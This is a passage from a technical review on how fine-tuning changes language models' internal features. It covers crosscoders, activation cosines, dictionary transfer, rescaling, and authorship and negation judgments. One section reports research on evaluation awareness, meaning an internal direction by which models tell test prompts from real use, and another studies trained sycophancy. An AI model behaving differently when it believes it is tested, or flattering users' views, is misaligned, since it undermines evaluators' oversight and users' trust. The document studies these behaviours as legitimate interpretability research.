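$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

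If a concept exists only in the chat model, a direction for it does not help reconstruct the base model's activations, so training should shrink $d_j^{\text{base}}$ towards zero. Researchers therefore took a near-zero base direction as a sign that fine-tuning had created the feature. They usually call a latent "chat-only" if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

The inference does not work in reverse, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed. The original crosscoder keeps its dictionary sparse by charging each latent a penalty of

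$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right),$$

and this penalty can produce chat-only latents for concepts that both models have. If a concept is present but faint in the base model, shortening its base direction to zero may save more in penalty than it costs in reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

Their other artefact, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. Take a concept with activation 3 and a direction of length 1 in both models. The penalty for a shared latent is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The crosscoder could instead use one latent with a zero base direction and another with a zero chat direction. Their combined penalty is also 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6, and they reconstruct both models equally well. The loss is therefore the same either way, but an analyst who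 finds the separate latents would report that fine-tuning had removed one feature and created another. Decoupling is especially likely to mislead when a concept keeps its direction but fires in some new contexts after tuning.

To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only latent and found the multiple $\beta$ of its chat contribution, $f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$, that best fits the base model's activations. They divided this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To distinguish the two artefacts, they applied the test separately to the crosscoder's base reconstruction and to its reconstruction error. A decoupled concept appears in the reconstruction because other latents have rebuilt it, while a shrunken one appears in the error.

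On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents chat-only. Most of them failed the test, which required a ratio below 0.5 for the reconstruction and below 0.2 for the error. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that has no penalty on length and instead keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text, a rule called BatchTopK. A shared latent uses one of the kept places and a decoupled pair uses two, which favors sharing. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer latents chat-only, but most of those passed. More of its 3,176 most chat-leaning latents passed than of the original crosscoder's 3,176, at every threshold the researchers set.

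Some of the surviving latents are quite specific. One had an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?". Others activate on false statements by the user or on particular grounds for refusing a request.

These latents also affect the output. The researchers added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how far the next-token probabilities still were from the chat model's own. With the improved crosscoder, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 latents closed 50% of the gap over the opening tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the less specific half. Over whole responses, however, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as everything it captured, so its latents are an incomplete list of what tuning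 changed.

About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A base model may have had little chance to learn about these markers in pretraining, so these latents could be new partly because the input is new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in tuning from an old one whose pattern of activation has shifted. Their corrected results do show that the chat model's activations contain components that the base model's lack on the same text, though the concepts behind those components may not be new.

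### What a high cosine can hide

A simpler test for rewriting compares whole activation vectors. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the activations before and after tuning at the same layer and token, their cosine is

$$\cos(h_0, h_1) = \frac{h_0 \cdot h_1}{\lVert h_0\rVert\,\lVert h_1\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. He began with the instruction-tuned version, so his comparison is between a tuned model and a further-tuned one.

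At the three layers Chopra examined, the average cosine between raw activations never fell below 0.960. He then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the starting model and took the cosine between the two lists of latent activations. For the sentence task at layer 22, the raw cosine was 0.960 and the sparse cosine was 0.557 (0.509 in the paper's introduction). For refusal training at the same layer, they were 0.980 and 0.707. The difference was much smaller at layer 7, where the sentence task gave 0.996 and 0.874.

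A raw cosine of 0.96 leaves more room for change than it seems to. If two vectors of equal length have that cosine, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. A few very large coordinates can hide even more. Suppose one coordinate is 100 in both models and the remaining 1,151 coordinates of Gemma 3 1B's stream form a vector of length 20. If fine-tuning replaced that vector with another of the same length at right angles to it, the cosine would be

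$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 20^2} = 0.96,$$

although everything those 1,151 coordinates encoded had changed.

Tsatsos compared the safety direction in the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the one in the base model. The raw cosine between them varied from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which group of prompts he left out. After he divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, the cosine averaged 0.820 ± 0.007. Chopra didn't rescale his activations, so his values above 0.96 are poor evidence that tuning left the representation unchanged.

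The sparse cosine might err in the other direction. As Chopra argues, any change in the frozen autoencoder's output reflects a genuine shift in the model, but the autoencoder can exaggerate the size of that shift. It sets a latent to zero when its activation is below a threshold. With a threshold of 5, a change from (5.1, 5.1) to (5.1, 4.9) becomes a change to (5.1, 0), and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.71 instead of almost 1. A large dictionary can also exaggerate the shift. Chopra's main results use 262,144 latents for a space of 1,152 dimensions, so many directions must lie close together, and a slight turn may shift activity from one latent to a near neighbour. The latent activations before and after fine-tuning would then look quite different, even though the vectors they reconstruct are almost the same.

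Chopra found the drop with dictionaries of 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents. This is evidence against crowding as the whole explanation, but it doesn't address the threshold. A useful control would be to add random vectors to the starting model's activations, scaled to give a raw cosine of 0.96, and then measure the sparse cosine. If that also fell to around 0.56, the drop would not be specific to fine-tuning. Chopra perturbed activations only along the main directions in which training had changed them.

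Some of the gap between the two cosines may arise because the autoencoder subtracts a constant vector before computing its latents. In the example above, subtracting the shared 100 would lower the cosine from 0.96 to 0, and 0 would be the accurate value. Chopra's experiment does not show how much of the drop comes from hidden rewriting and how much from the dictionary.

His more specific claim, that refusal training acts unusually early in the network, has weaker support. He reports 30 disrupted latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, whereas layer 22 usually has more. But he selected the ten most disrupted latents for each direction of change that stood out statistically, so these counts reflect only the number of such directions, three at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

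### Reusing a base model's dictionary

An analyst can also test whether a dictionary learned from the base model still reconstructs the tuned model's activations. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced a middle layer's activations in a chat model with a base dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base dictionary did nearly as well as one trained on the chat model. It failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. It also failed on activations with very large norms, which the researchers excluded from the main comparison. These were less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks.

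*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, extended the test to models tuned for narrower tasks and found a similar split. For a version of Mistral-7B tuned on mathematics, inserting the base dictionary's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.16, compared with 0.15 in the base model. The share of variance explained fell from 0.68 to 0.58, so a reconstruction can get worse without much effect on prediction. For a version of Gemma v1 2B tuned first on instructions and then on Python, the increase in loss was 4.21, compared with 0.51 in the base model, and the reconstruction was far worse than a constant guess. About a tenth of the sampled latents still had activations that correlated above 0.8 with those in the base model.

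In the Mistral comparison, the raw cosine between the base and mathematics models was 0.965, close to Chopra's lowest value, yet the activations of individual latents had an average correlation of 0.958. That correlation compares one latent across tokens, whereas Chopra's sparse-feature cosine compares all latents on one token, and the layers and dictionaries also differ. Even so, a raw cosine of about 0.96 evidently doesn't determine how much the sparse features change.

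Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of the model from that of the text in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text increased the variance that the base dictionaries left unexplained by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so most of the deterioration came from the unfamiliar text. The dictionaries still captured much of what the chat activations contained at the 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, where the raw cosine between the two models was below 0.9. Different latents were active in the two models at those tokens, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to existing features firing on different inputs.

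Good reconstruction is evidence against wholesale rewriting of the kind that seems to have occurred in Gemma v1 2B, but it is weak evidence about any single feature. A dictionary with many more directions than dimensions can often rebuild a rotated feature by combining others, and a feature active on only a few tokens adds little to the average error even if the dictionary misses it entirely. Galichin and colleagues found that the base dictionary transfers for pairs including Gemma 2 2B, and Minder and colleagues found components specific to the chat model in that same pair.

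## When a feature keeps its direction and changes size

Fine-tuning can also keep a feature's direction and make its activations larger or smaller. In the worked example with a linear readout, shrinking a feature to a tenth of its size reduced its effect to a tenth. In a transformer, the effect need not change in proportion to the feature's size. Each block receives a normalised copy of the residual stream, so a feature's effect depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. Attention and the MLPs then respond to it nonlinearly.

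### Size relative to the rest of the stream

Leaving out its learned multipliers, RMSNorm divides a vector $h$ of $d$ coordinates by its root mean square:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{h}{\text{rms}(h)}, \qquad \text{rms}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

Suppose the state is (9, 3, 3, 1), with the feature in the first coordinate. The mean of the squares is 25, so the root mean square is 5 and the normalised state is (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2). Dividing the whole vector by 3 also divides the root mean square by 3, so the normalised state stays the same. Dividing only the first coordinate by 3 gives (3, 3, 3, 1), which normalises to roughly (1.13, 1.13, 1.13, 0.38). The feature's normalised value falls by only 37%, although its original value fell by two thirds, and the normalised value of every other coordinate rises by 89%.

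In general, let $s$ be the feature's share of the vector's squared length, and let training multiply the feature by $c$. If the rest of the vector is at right angles to the feature, normalisation turns that factor into

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + s(c^2 - 1)}}$$

for the feature and $1/\sqrt{1 + s(c^2-1)}$ for everything else. The share in the example is 81%, which is far more than a typical feature would have among thousands of coordinates. At a share of 1%, dividing the feature by ten divides its normalised value by almost exactly ten and raises the rest by only 0.5%. Multiplying it by ten is not the mirror image. The normalised value grows 7.1 times, and everything else shrinks by 29%. Strong amplification of one feature therefore weakens the others, even if training did nothing to them directly.

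Shrinking the whole vector leaves only the next block's input unaffected. That block produces the same output as before but adds it to a shorter vector. Suppose the block's output is (0, 0, 0, 4). Adding this to the original state gives the last coordinate a normalised value of 0.90, while adding it to the state divided by 3 gives 1.59. The network's output stays the same only if all the later blocks' contributions shrink by the same factor.

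A feature's share of the residual stream can also fall because other features have grown. To tell whether the feature itself shrank, an analyst needs to measure its activation as well as the length of the residual stream vector.

### From the normalised stream to the answer

An attention head scores each available position by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the position being scored. It exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get attention weights. Suppose there are seven available positions, and a feature in the key adds 2 to the score of the correct one while the others score 0. The correct position gets a weight of $e^2/(e^2 + 6) = 0.55$. Doubling the feature's normalised value raises the weight to 0.90, and halving it lowers the weight to 0.31. If the query and the key both depend on the feature, doubling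 it in both quadruples its contribution to the score. A feature that adds the same amount to the score at every position has no effect on the weights, whatever its size.

In the MLP, a change of size matters most near a neuron's threshold. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, 2a - 3)$, where $a$ is the normalised activation. At $a = 2$ the output is 1. A 50% increase in $a$ triples the output, and a 25% decrease takes it to 0. Real activation functions are usually smoother, but amplification can still make a faint feature strong enough to start having an effect. The resulting behaviour would look new even though the feature was already there.

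After the last layer, the network normalises the stream again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, so the feature contributes to each token's score in proportion to its normalised size. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and the feature raises the log-odds of "yes" from 0 to 1, the probability of "yes" becomes 0.73. Doubling the contribution raises it to 0.88. Halving a contribution of 6 would lower the probability only from 0.998 to 0.953. The model's usual answer can therefore survive a large change in the feature's size, though even a small change can reverse an answer that was nearly balanced.

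### Why a small feature can look like a lost one

A penalty on a probe's weights can make a small feature look lost, which is why Li and colleagues could recover their shrunken feature with least squares but hardly at all with ridge regression. A single activation is enough to show how this happens. Let the property $y$ have mean 0 and let the activation be exactly $c\,y$, so that no information is missing at any nonzero $c$. With $S = \sum y^2$, the ridge probe predicts

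$$\hat{y} = k\,y, \qquad k = \frac{c^2 S}{c^2 S + \lambda}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - (1 - k)^2.$$

For $S = 100$ and a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the original activation ($c = 1$) gives $k = 0.99$ and an $R^2$ above 0.999. At $c = 0.03$, $k$ is 0.083 and $R^2$ is 0.16. Without the penalty, $k$ is 1 in both cases. The ridge predictions at $c = 0.03$ still vary linearly with the property, but about twelve times too weakly, so their correlation with it is still 1. If $R^2$ collapses while the correlation stays intact, the penalty may be responsible.

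Li and colleagues avoid the problem by whitening the activations, which gives every direction the same variance, and by fitting the probe without a penalty. They also check that $R^2$ stays the same after multiplying the activations by a random invertible matrix. The original crosscoder has a related weakness, since its penalty on length can make a faint feature look absent from one of the models.

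Shrinking a feature can destroy information if unrelated activity along the same direction doesn't shrink with it. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 along its direction, and the unrelated activity has a standard deviation of 0.2. A probe restricted to that direction reaches an $R^2$ of 0.96. If training multiplies both by 0.03, the best unpenalised probe does just as well. If training shrinks only the feature by that factor, $R^2$ falls to 0.02, and the feature is also harder to recover for a later layer that depends on this direction. The feature's size is the same in both cases, but the unpenalised probe's $R^2$ distinguishes them. Li and colleagues could still decode a component in most of the trained networks where its share of the variance fell sharply.

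### A circuit that fine-tuning strengthened

An early study of strengthening, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), gave the first Llama 7B prompts that place objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and end with "Box F contains the". The base model named the right object 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, and one fine-tuned on conversations scored 67%.

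Prakash and colleagues traced the base model's answers to a circuit of 72 attention heads. Some of these heads locate the queried object in the prompt, others carry that position to the end of the prompt, and the "value fetchers" use it to attend to the object and copy it into the output. To test the circuit, they replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages and left the MLPs running. The base model still scored 66%. With the same 72 heads, the arithmetic models scored 73% and 72%, which is better than the whole base model but accounts for less than half of the gain. A new search in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original ones. The additional heads did the same kinds of work.

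To find which step had improved, they copied head outputs from a tuned model into the base model while it processed the same prompt. Copying only the value fetchers' outputs raised the base model's accuracy to that of the tuned model, and copying the outputs of the heads that carry the position also helped considerably. The base model's later layers could evidently use these activations without adjustment, which suggests that tuning had not moved the information to unrelated directions.

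Whether the activations grew is less clear. Prakash and colleagues interpret the result as an enhanced representation of the object, but their main analysis does not compare vector lengths. A patched value fetcher could improve performance by writing a larger vector in the old direction or by attending to the right object more often. The patched heads also came from the tuned model's larger circuit, so some of the improvement may come from heads that did not have this role before tuning.

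These explanations can overlap. In the attention example above, doubling a feature raised the weight on the correct position from 0.55 to 0.90. A head's output is an attention-weighted average of what it copies from each position, so the correct object's share of that output would grow by the same amount. A larger position signal could therefore produce a larger object signal one step later. A more direct test of rescaling would be to multiply the base heads' outputs by a constant and check how close accuracy comes to 82%.

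### Better separation without a measured change in size

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) describe another representation as amplified by fine-tuning. They looked for a direction that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary use. They took 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025), which differ only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and averaged the differences between each pair's last-token activations. They then tested whether the direction separated real conversations from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In each of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the AUC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer.

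The test was repeated on OLMo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, after each stage of training. The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt. The AUC rose after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed about level after DPO and in the final reasoning model.

A higher AUC cannot show that a feature was rescaled. The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the prompts, so multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change it. For the AUC to rise, the order of some prompts must change, for example because the gap between the groups grew relative to the spread within them. The direction also turned, with a cosine to the base direction of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, or angles of about 44° and 34°. Among the three later stages, the cosines were at least 0.998. In the terms used here, supervised fine-tuning rotated an existing feature and made it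 easier to separate. Heidari and colleagues compare AUCs and directions across stages, but not the size of the gap relative to the stream, which they would have to measure to show rescaling.

The behavioural results are also inconclusive. A judge model rated how clearly each answer to a MASK prompt expressed awareness of being tested, on a scale from 0 to 3. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers rated above 0 rose from 0.5% in the base model to 3.7% after supervised fine-tuning. But across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the rating was below 0.19 in every model, close to the result for random directions.

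Steering had a clearer effect. Adding the direction with its evaluation-like sign raised the average rating by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, but by only 0.2 in the final 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Heidari and colleagues scaled the steering vector to the average length of the activations, so a given strength was similar in relative size across models. In the smaller OLMo model, the peak effect grew with each training stage. The direction hardly moved after supervised fine-tuning, so the later growth suggests that the network's response to it changed. In the larger model, the effect was largest in the base version, fell after supervised fine-tuning, and partly recovered in the reasoning model.

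### What Wang and colleagues' measures leave out

Wang and colleagues compared training methods more directly. They trained copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model to show more or less of two behaviours, getting stuck in repetition and agreeing with the user's stated views (sycophancy). Some copies received supervised fine-tuning, some DPO, and some both in sequence.

For each behaviour, a sparse classifier selected the MLP neurons whose activity best predicted it, 26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy in the base model. Wang and colleagues then found the few directions that account for 90% of the variance among those neurons. They call this set of directions a chart. To compare charts $U_a$ and $U_b$ with $r$ directions each, they compute

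$$S(a,b) = \frac{1}{r}\lVert U_a^{\top}U_b\rVert_F^2,$$

the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. It is 1 for identical charts and 0 for charts at right angles. They also measure "retention", which is how well the base model's chart separates cases with and without the behaviour in the tuned model, divided by how well the tuned model's own chart does.

| Training aim | SFT: overlap and mean angle | DPO: overlap and mean angle | SFT: retention | DPO: retention |
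|---|---|---|---|---|
| More repetition | 0.693, 27.8° | 0.960, 3.6° | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Less repetition | 0.711, 25.8° | 0.920, 7.2° | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| More sycophancy | 0.773, 24.7° | 0.938, 10.1° | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.804, 22.0° | 0.939, 9.7° | 0.81 | 1.00 |

SFT left an average overlap of 0.745 and a mean angle of 25.07°, compared with 0.939 and 7.64° for DPO. Running DPO after SFT did not restore the original chart, and the mean angles in those runs were between 29° and 36°. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite and that reward-based training, for which DPO is their controlled example, mainly reweights.

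The directions turned unevenly, which the averages don't show. If every direction had turned by 3.6° in the first DPO run, the overlap would be 0.996. It was 0.960, so a few directions must have turned much further while most stayed nearly in place. Retention is also high after SFT, so the old chart usually remained a good guide to the behaviour even after the new one had turned.

Wang and colleagues' "reweighting" covers changes in "occupancy", which is where the model's states lie within the chart. These changes may or may not come from rescaling. The term also covers changes in "gain", which is the effect that intervening along the chart has on behaviour. Gain corresponds roughly to the readout weight.

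None of these quantities isolates a change of size, because Wang and colleagues standardise each neuron's activity before they compute the chart. If they standardise each checkpoint separately, a neuron that has become three times as active on every prompt will have the same standardised activity as before. Rescaling neurons unequally can also rotate a feature's direction. If two neurons carry a feature equally, its direction is (1, 1), and shrinking the second neuron's activity tenfold rotates it by 39° to (1, 0.1). Standardising each checkpoint separately would remove this rotation too.

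A second set of features comes closer to measuring effective size. For each neuron, Wang and colleagues multiply the magnitude of its activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector, then divide by the length of the MLP block's output. If a neuron's activation shrinks tenfold and its outgoing weights grow tenfold, the result stays the same. However, the measure ignores signs, so it cannot distinguish a neuron that supports the block's output from one that partly cancels it.

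The comparison between SFT and DPO is also confounded by the size of the behavioural change. On both behavioural scores the study gives for each run, the DPO runs meant to increase a behaviour ended within 0.04 of those meant to decrease it. For sycophancy, the corresponding SFT runs ended more than 0.3 apart. DPO may have preserved the charts partly because it changed the behaviour less. A fairer test would compare runs with equal behavioural change.

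A preserved chart also does not show what changed instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results for occupancy and gain depend on the condition and the estimator. After instruction tuning, the gain for sycophancy rises from 0.10 to 0.25 in the public Llama 3.1 8B models but falls from 0.17 to 0.01 in Gemma 2 9B.

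## When later layers read a preserved feature differently

Reweighting would produce a fall in gain like the one in Gemma 2 9B. The weight that later layers give a feature can shrink, fall to zero or change sign. Training can also make one answer more likely on every prompt, which changes behaviour without changing how later layers use any feature. It is hard to tell from accuracy which of these changes happened. Two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how observers tell a signal from noise, distinguish them better.

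### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a model has to judge whether an AI or a human wrote a text, and answers "AI" when the score

$$s = w\,a + n + b$$

is positive. The feature's activation $a$ averages +1 on AI texts and −1 on human texts, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The term $n$ stands for everything else about a text that affects the score, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $b$ is the same for all texts.

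Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the separation between the classes that Tsatsos calculated from AUC, here applied to the model's own scores. An AUC of 0.5 gives a $d'$ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives 1, and an AUC of 0.24 gives −1. The criterion $c$ measures a general leaning towards one answer. If the model calls a share $H$ of the AI texts and a share $F$ of the human texts "AI", then

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right],$$

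which is positive when the model leans towards "human".

| Change | $w$ | $b$ | $d'$ | $c$ | AI texts called "AI" | Human texts called "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 1.79 | 0 | 81% | 19% |
| Weight lowered | 0.2 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 58% | 42% |
| Weight removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Weight inverted | −2 | 0 | −1.79 | 0 | 19% | 81% |
| Threshold shifted | 2 | −5 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 9% | 0.1% |

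With equal numbers of AI and human texts, the lowered weight gives an accuracy of 58% and the shifted threshold gives 54%. Accuracy alone would hardly distinguish the two models, although the one with the shifted threshold still ranks the texts as well as the original. The lower weight reduces $d'$ because $n$ stays the same size. If training had also divided $n$ by ten, $d'$ would still be 1.79.

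Shifting the threshold adds the same amount to every score, so it can't change the order of the texts or $d'$. A negative $d'$, meaning sensitivity below chance, therefore can't come from a shifted threshold alone. It doesn't prove that $w$ has changed sign, because $n$ may contain other features that happen to point the wrong way in a particular set of texts.

Laubrock found both patterns in commercial models in a pilot. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the AI messages he used, but recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own messages, respectively, as AI-written. Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still ranked the messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so much of its failure came from where it set its threshold. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini had AUCs between 0.20 and 0.34, which means it usually rated human messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI messages,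 and a misplaced threshold can't explain that.

### Answers that run against the evidence

Laubrock's main study compares six open base models with their final post-trained versions on three sets of German texts. The sets contain 300 short chat messages (61 by students), 103 segments of local newspaper articles, and 119 textbook summaries by humans, each paired with one by ChatGPT. He chose human texts that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. He asked every model whether a human or an AI had written each text. The score was the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the two options.

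Linear probes at two thirds of the network's depth separated the classes well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers separated them much less well. The table gives the $d'$ of those answers before and after post-training, on the same plain prompt.

| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
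| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and the mean change over the six families was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). Some base models already ranked the texts in the wrong order, so post-training often worsened an existing misreading. The results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Over three versions of the prompt, the mean change was −0.29, but sensitivity fell with all three in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

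These scores describe graded preferences that seldom changed the final answer. In 23 of the 36 conditions in the table, the model gave the same answer, either "human" or "AI", to more than 95% of the texts. A user who saw only those answers might reasonably have blamed the threshold. Laubrock cites an account by Villuri and colleagues that explains gaps between probes and answers this way. That account fits the constant answers but cannot explain the reversed rankings in the scores.

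To check that criterion and sensitivity can change separately in these models, he added a sentence stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. Going from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and $d'$ by only 0.14. The readout's response to the stated share also changed with post-training. The stated odds rise by a factor of 16, so an ideal observer's log-odds would rise by $\ln 16 = 2.77$ for every text. The base models' scores rose by 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 3.67 to 10.93. Some of this was a general increase in scale, because the post-trained models' scores also varied more from text to text. Relative to that variation, the stated share gained influence in most models but not all.

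A reversed ranking suggests that a feature's weight has changed sign. In six of 17 tests, adding the direction from human to AI texts at the answer position shifted the model's answers further towards "human", and did so more than control directions did. Laubrock warns that this test is nearly circular, because moving from one class average towards the other at that position should roughly reproduce the reversed scores he had already measured.

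Another possible explanation is that the models apply one fixed rule to both kinds of text. Some properties that mark AI writing in a newspaper mark human writing in a chat, so such a rule could be right about newspapers and wrong about chats. A probe that Laubrock trained on the newspaper segments separated the chats with the wrong sign, with a median $d'$ of about −0.5 in the Gemma models. On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words and adjectives as signs of an AI, although both were more common in the students' messages. In Gemma 3 12B, the correlation between average word length and the score for "AI" rose from −0.04 to 0.24, and the correlation for adjectives from −0.06 to 0.27. The answer came to rely more on such cues, but long words and adjectives tend to occur together, so the correlations don't show which of them the model responds to.

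Labelled examples in the prompt corrected part of the error. With 16 examples, $d'$ rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats, so the models could evidently use the information once the examples showed how it related to the labels. The post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons.

### Early layers can change the readout

Three of the model families come with checkpoints from every stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during supervised fine-tuning, and OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50. Both stayed about level afterward. Laubrock used stitching and patching to find where in the network the drops occurred.

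Swapping the early layers changed the result substantially, which suggests that fine-tuning altered more than the last stage of the computation. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned one, $d'$ was 0.59, at least as good as the base model. With the first 8 layers from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model, it was −0.50. In OLMo 2, replacing the base model's first 6 layers with fine-tuned ones lowered $d'$ to −0.48, and replacing the fine-tuned model's first 16 layers with base ones raised it to −0.01.

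Both Apertus results lie outside the range between the two original models, and a hybrid with a single fine-tuned layer at the bottom scored 0.73, so joining the networks itself affects the results. The same hybrids behaved normally on a set of factual statements, but the original models scored well above chance on those, where a small disturbance does less harm. On the chats, early base layers removed the effect of fine-tuning, but early fine-tuned layers did not produce it. Stitching can show that some weights are enough to carry a change into another network, but not that those layers compute the change.

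Weights in early layers can still belong to the readout if the cut runs only through the text positions. For example, a layer 5 head that determines which information moves from the text to the question is then part of the readout.

Patching at mid-depth supports this reading. At layer 16, replacing the Apertus base model's states at the text positions with those of the fine-tuned model left its $d'$ at 0.43. Replacing its states at the positions after the text lowered $d'$ to −0.42. Putting the base model's states at those later positions into the fine-tuned model raised that model's $d'$ from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

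The two models differ below mid-depth. In OLMo 2, exchanging the text states transferred none of the change at any of the 12 layers tested. In Apertus, the fine-tuned text states transferred 22% to 46% of it at layers 2 to 12 and none from layer 14 onward. The instruction before the text, which already names the two possible answers, carried part of the change in the lower layers of both models. A null result at layer 16 is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the later positions have already attended to the recipient's own text states in the layers below.

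The probe results are similar. Moving a probe between the base and final models reduced its $d'$ by at most 0.15 on average at the text positions, at any depth. At the position that produces the answer, it reduced $d'$ by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Many probes at the text positions were at ceiling, which would hide a small change, so most of the useful evidence comes from the chats, where the largest loss was 0.16. After post-training, even a newly fitted probe did worse at the answer position on at least one set of texts in four of the six families, so some of the information there had become harder to decode.

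### Negation, where fine-tuning helped

The authorship texts are private, so Laubrock repeated the analysis on public data with statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Post-training had the opposite effect here. Probes at the last position of the prompt separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, but the answers of OLMo 2's base model had a $d'$ of only 0.80, and those of Apertus's base model had −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning raised these values to 3.36 and 4.54, the maximum the test allows. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already scored the maximum, and OLMo 3's score fell somewhat with post-training.

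On affirmative statements about a wider range of facts, the answers hardly changed in most models. OLMo 2's base answers had a $d'$ of 1.79 on these statements and its probe had 2.15, so the base model left little decodable information unused. The large gains came where the network encoded information that its answers didn't reflect.

In both base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe fitted on simple affirmative statements separated the negated statements with the wrong sign. The direction it found encodes whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not". The base models were probably reading this direction instead, but Laubrock did not test whether their answers followed it statement by statement. After fine-tuning, a probe fitted in the same way gave the correct sign, so the encoding at the last position had changed along with the answers.

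Stitching located this repair mostly in layers 9 to 16. The table shows the share of the post-training change that the base model acquired when it received the tuned model's states at one set of positions.

| Judgment and model | Text or statement positions | Positions after it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship, OLMo 2 | none at any layer | all from layer 12 |
| Authorship, Apertus | 22–46% at layers 2–12 | more than all from layer 4 |
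| Negation, OLMo 2 | up to 82%, at layer 12 | 97% at layer 16 |
| Negation, Apertus | up to 23%, at layer 14 | 96% at layer 10 |
| Negation, Gemma 3 4B | up to 19%, at layer 11 | 97% at layer 20 of 34 |
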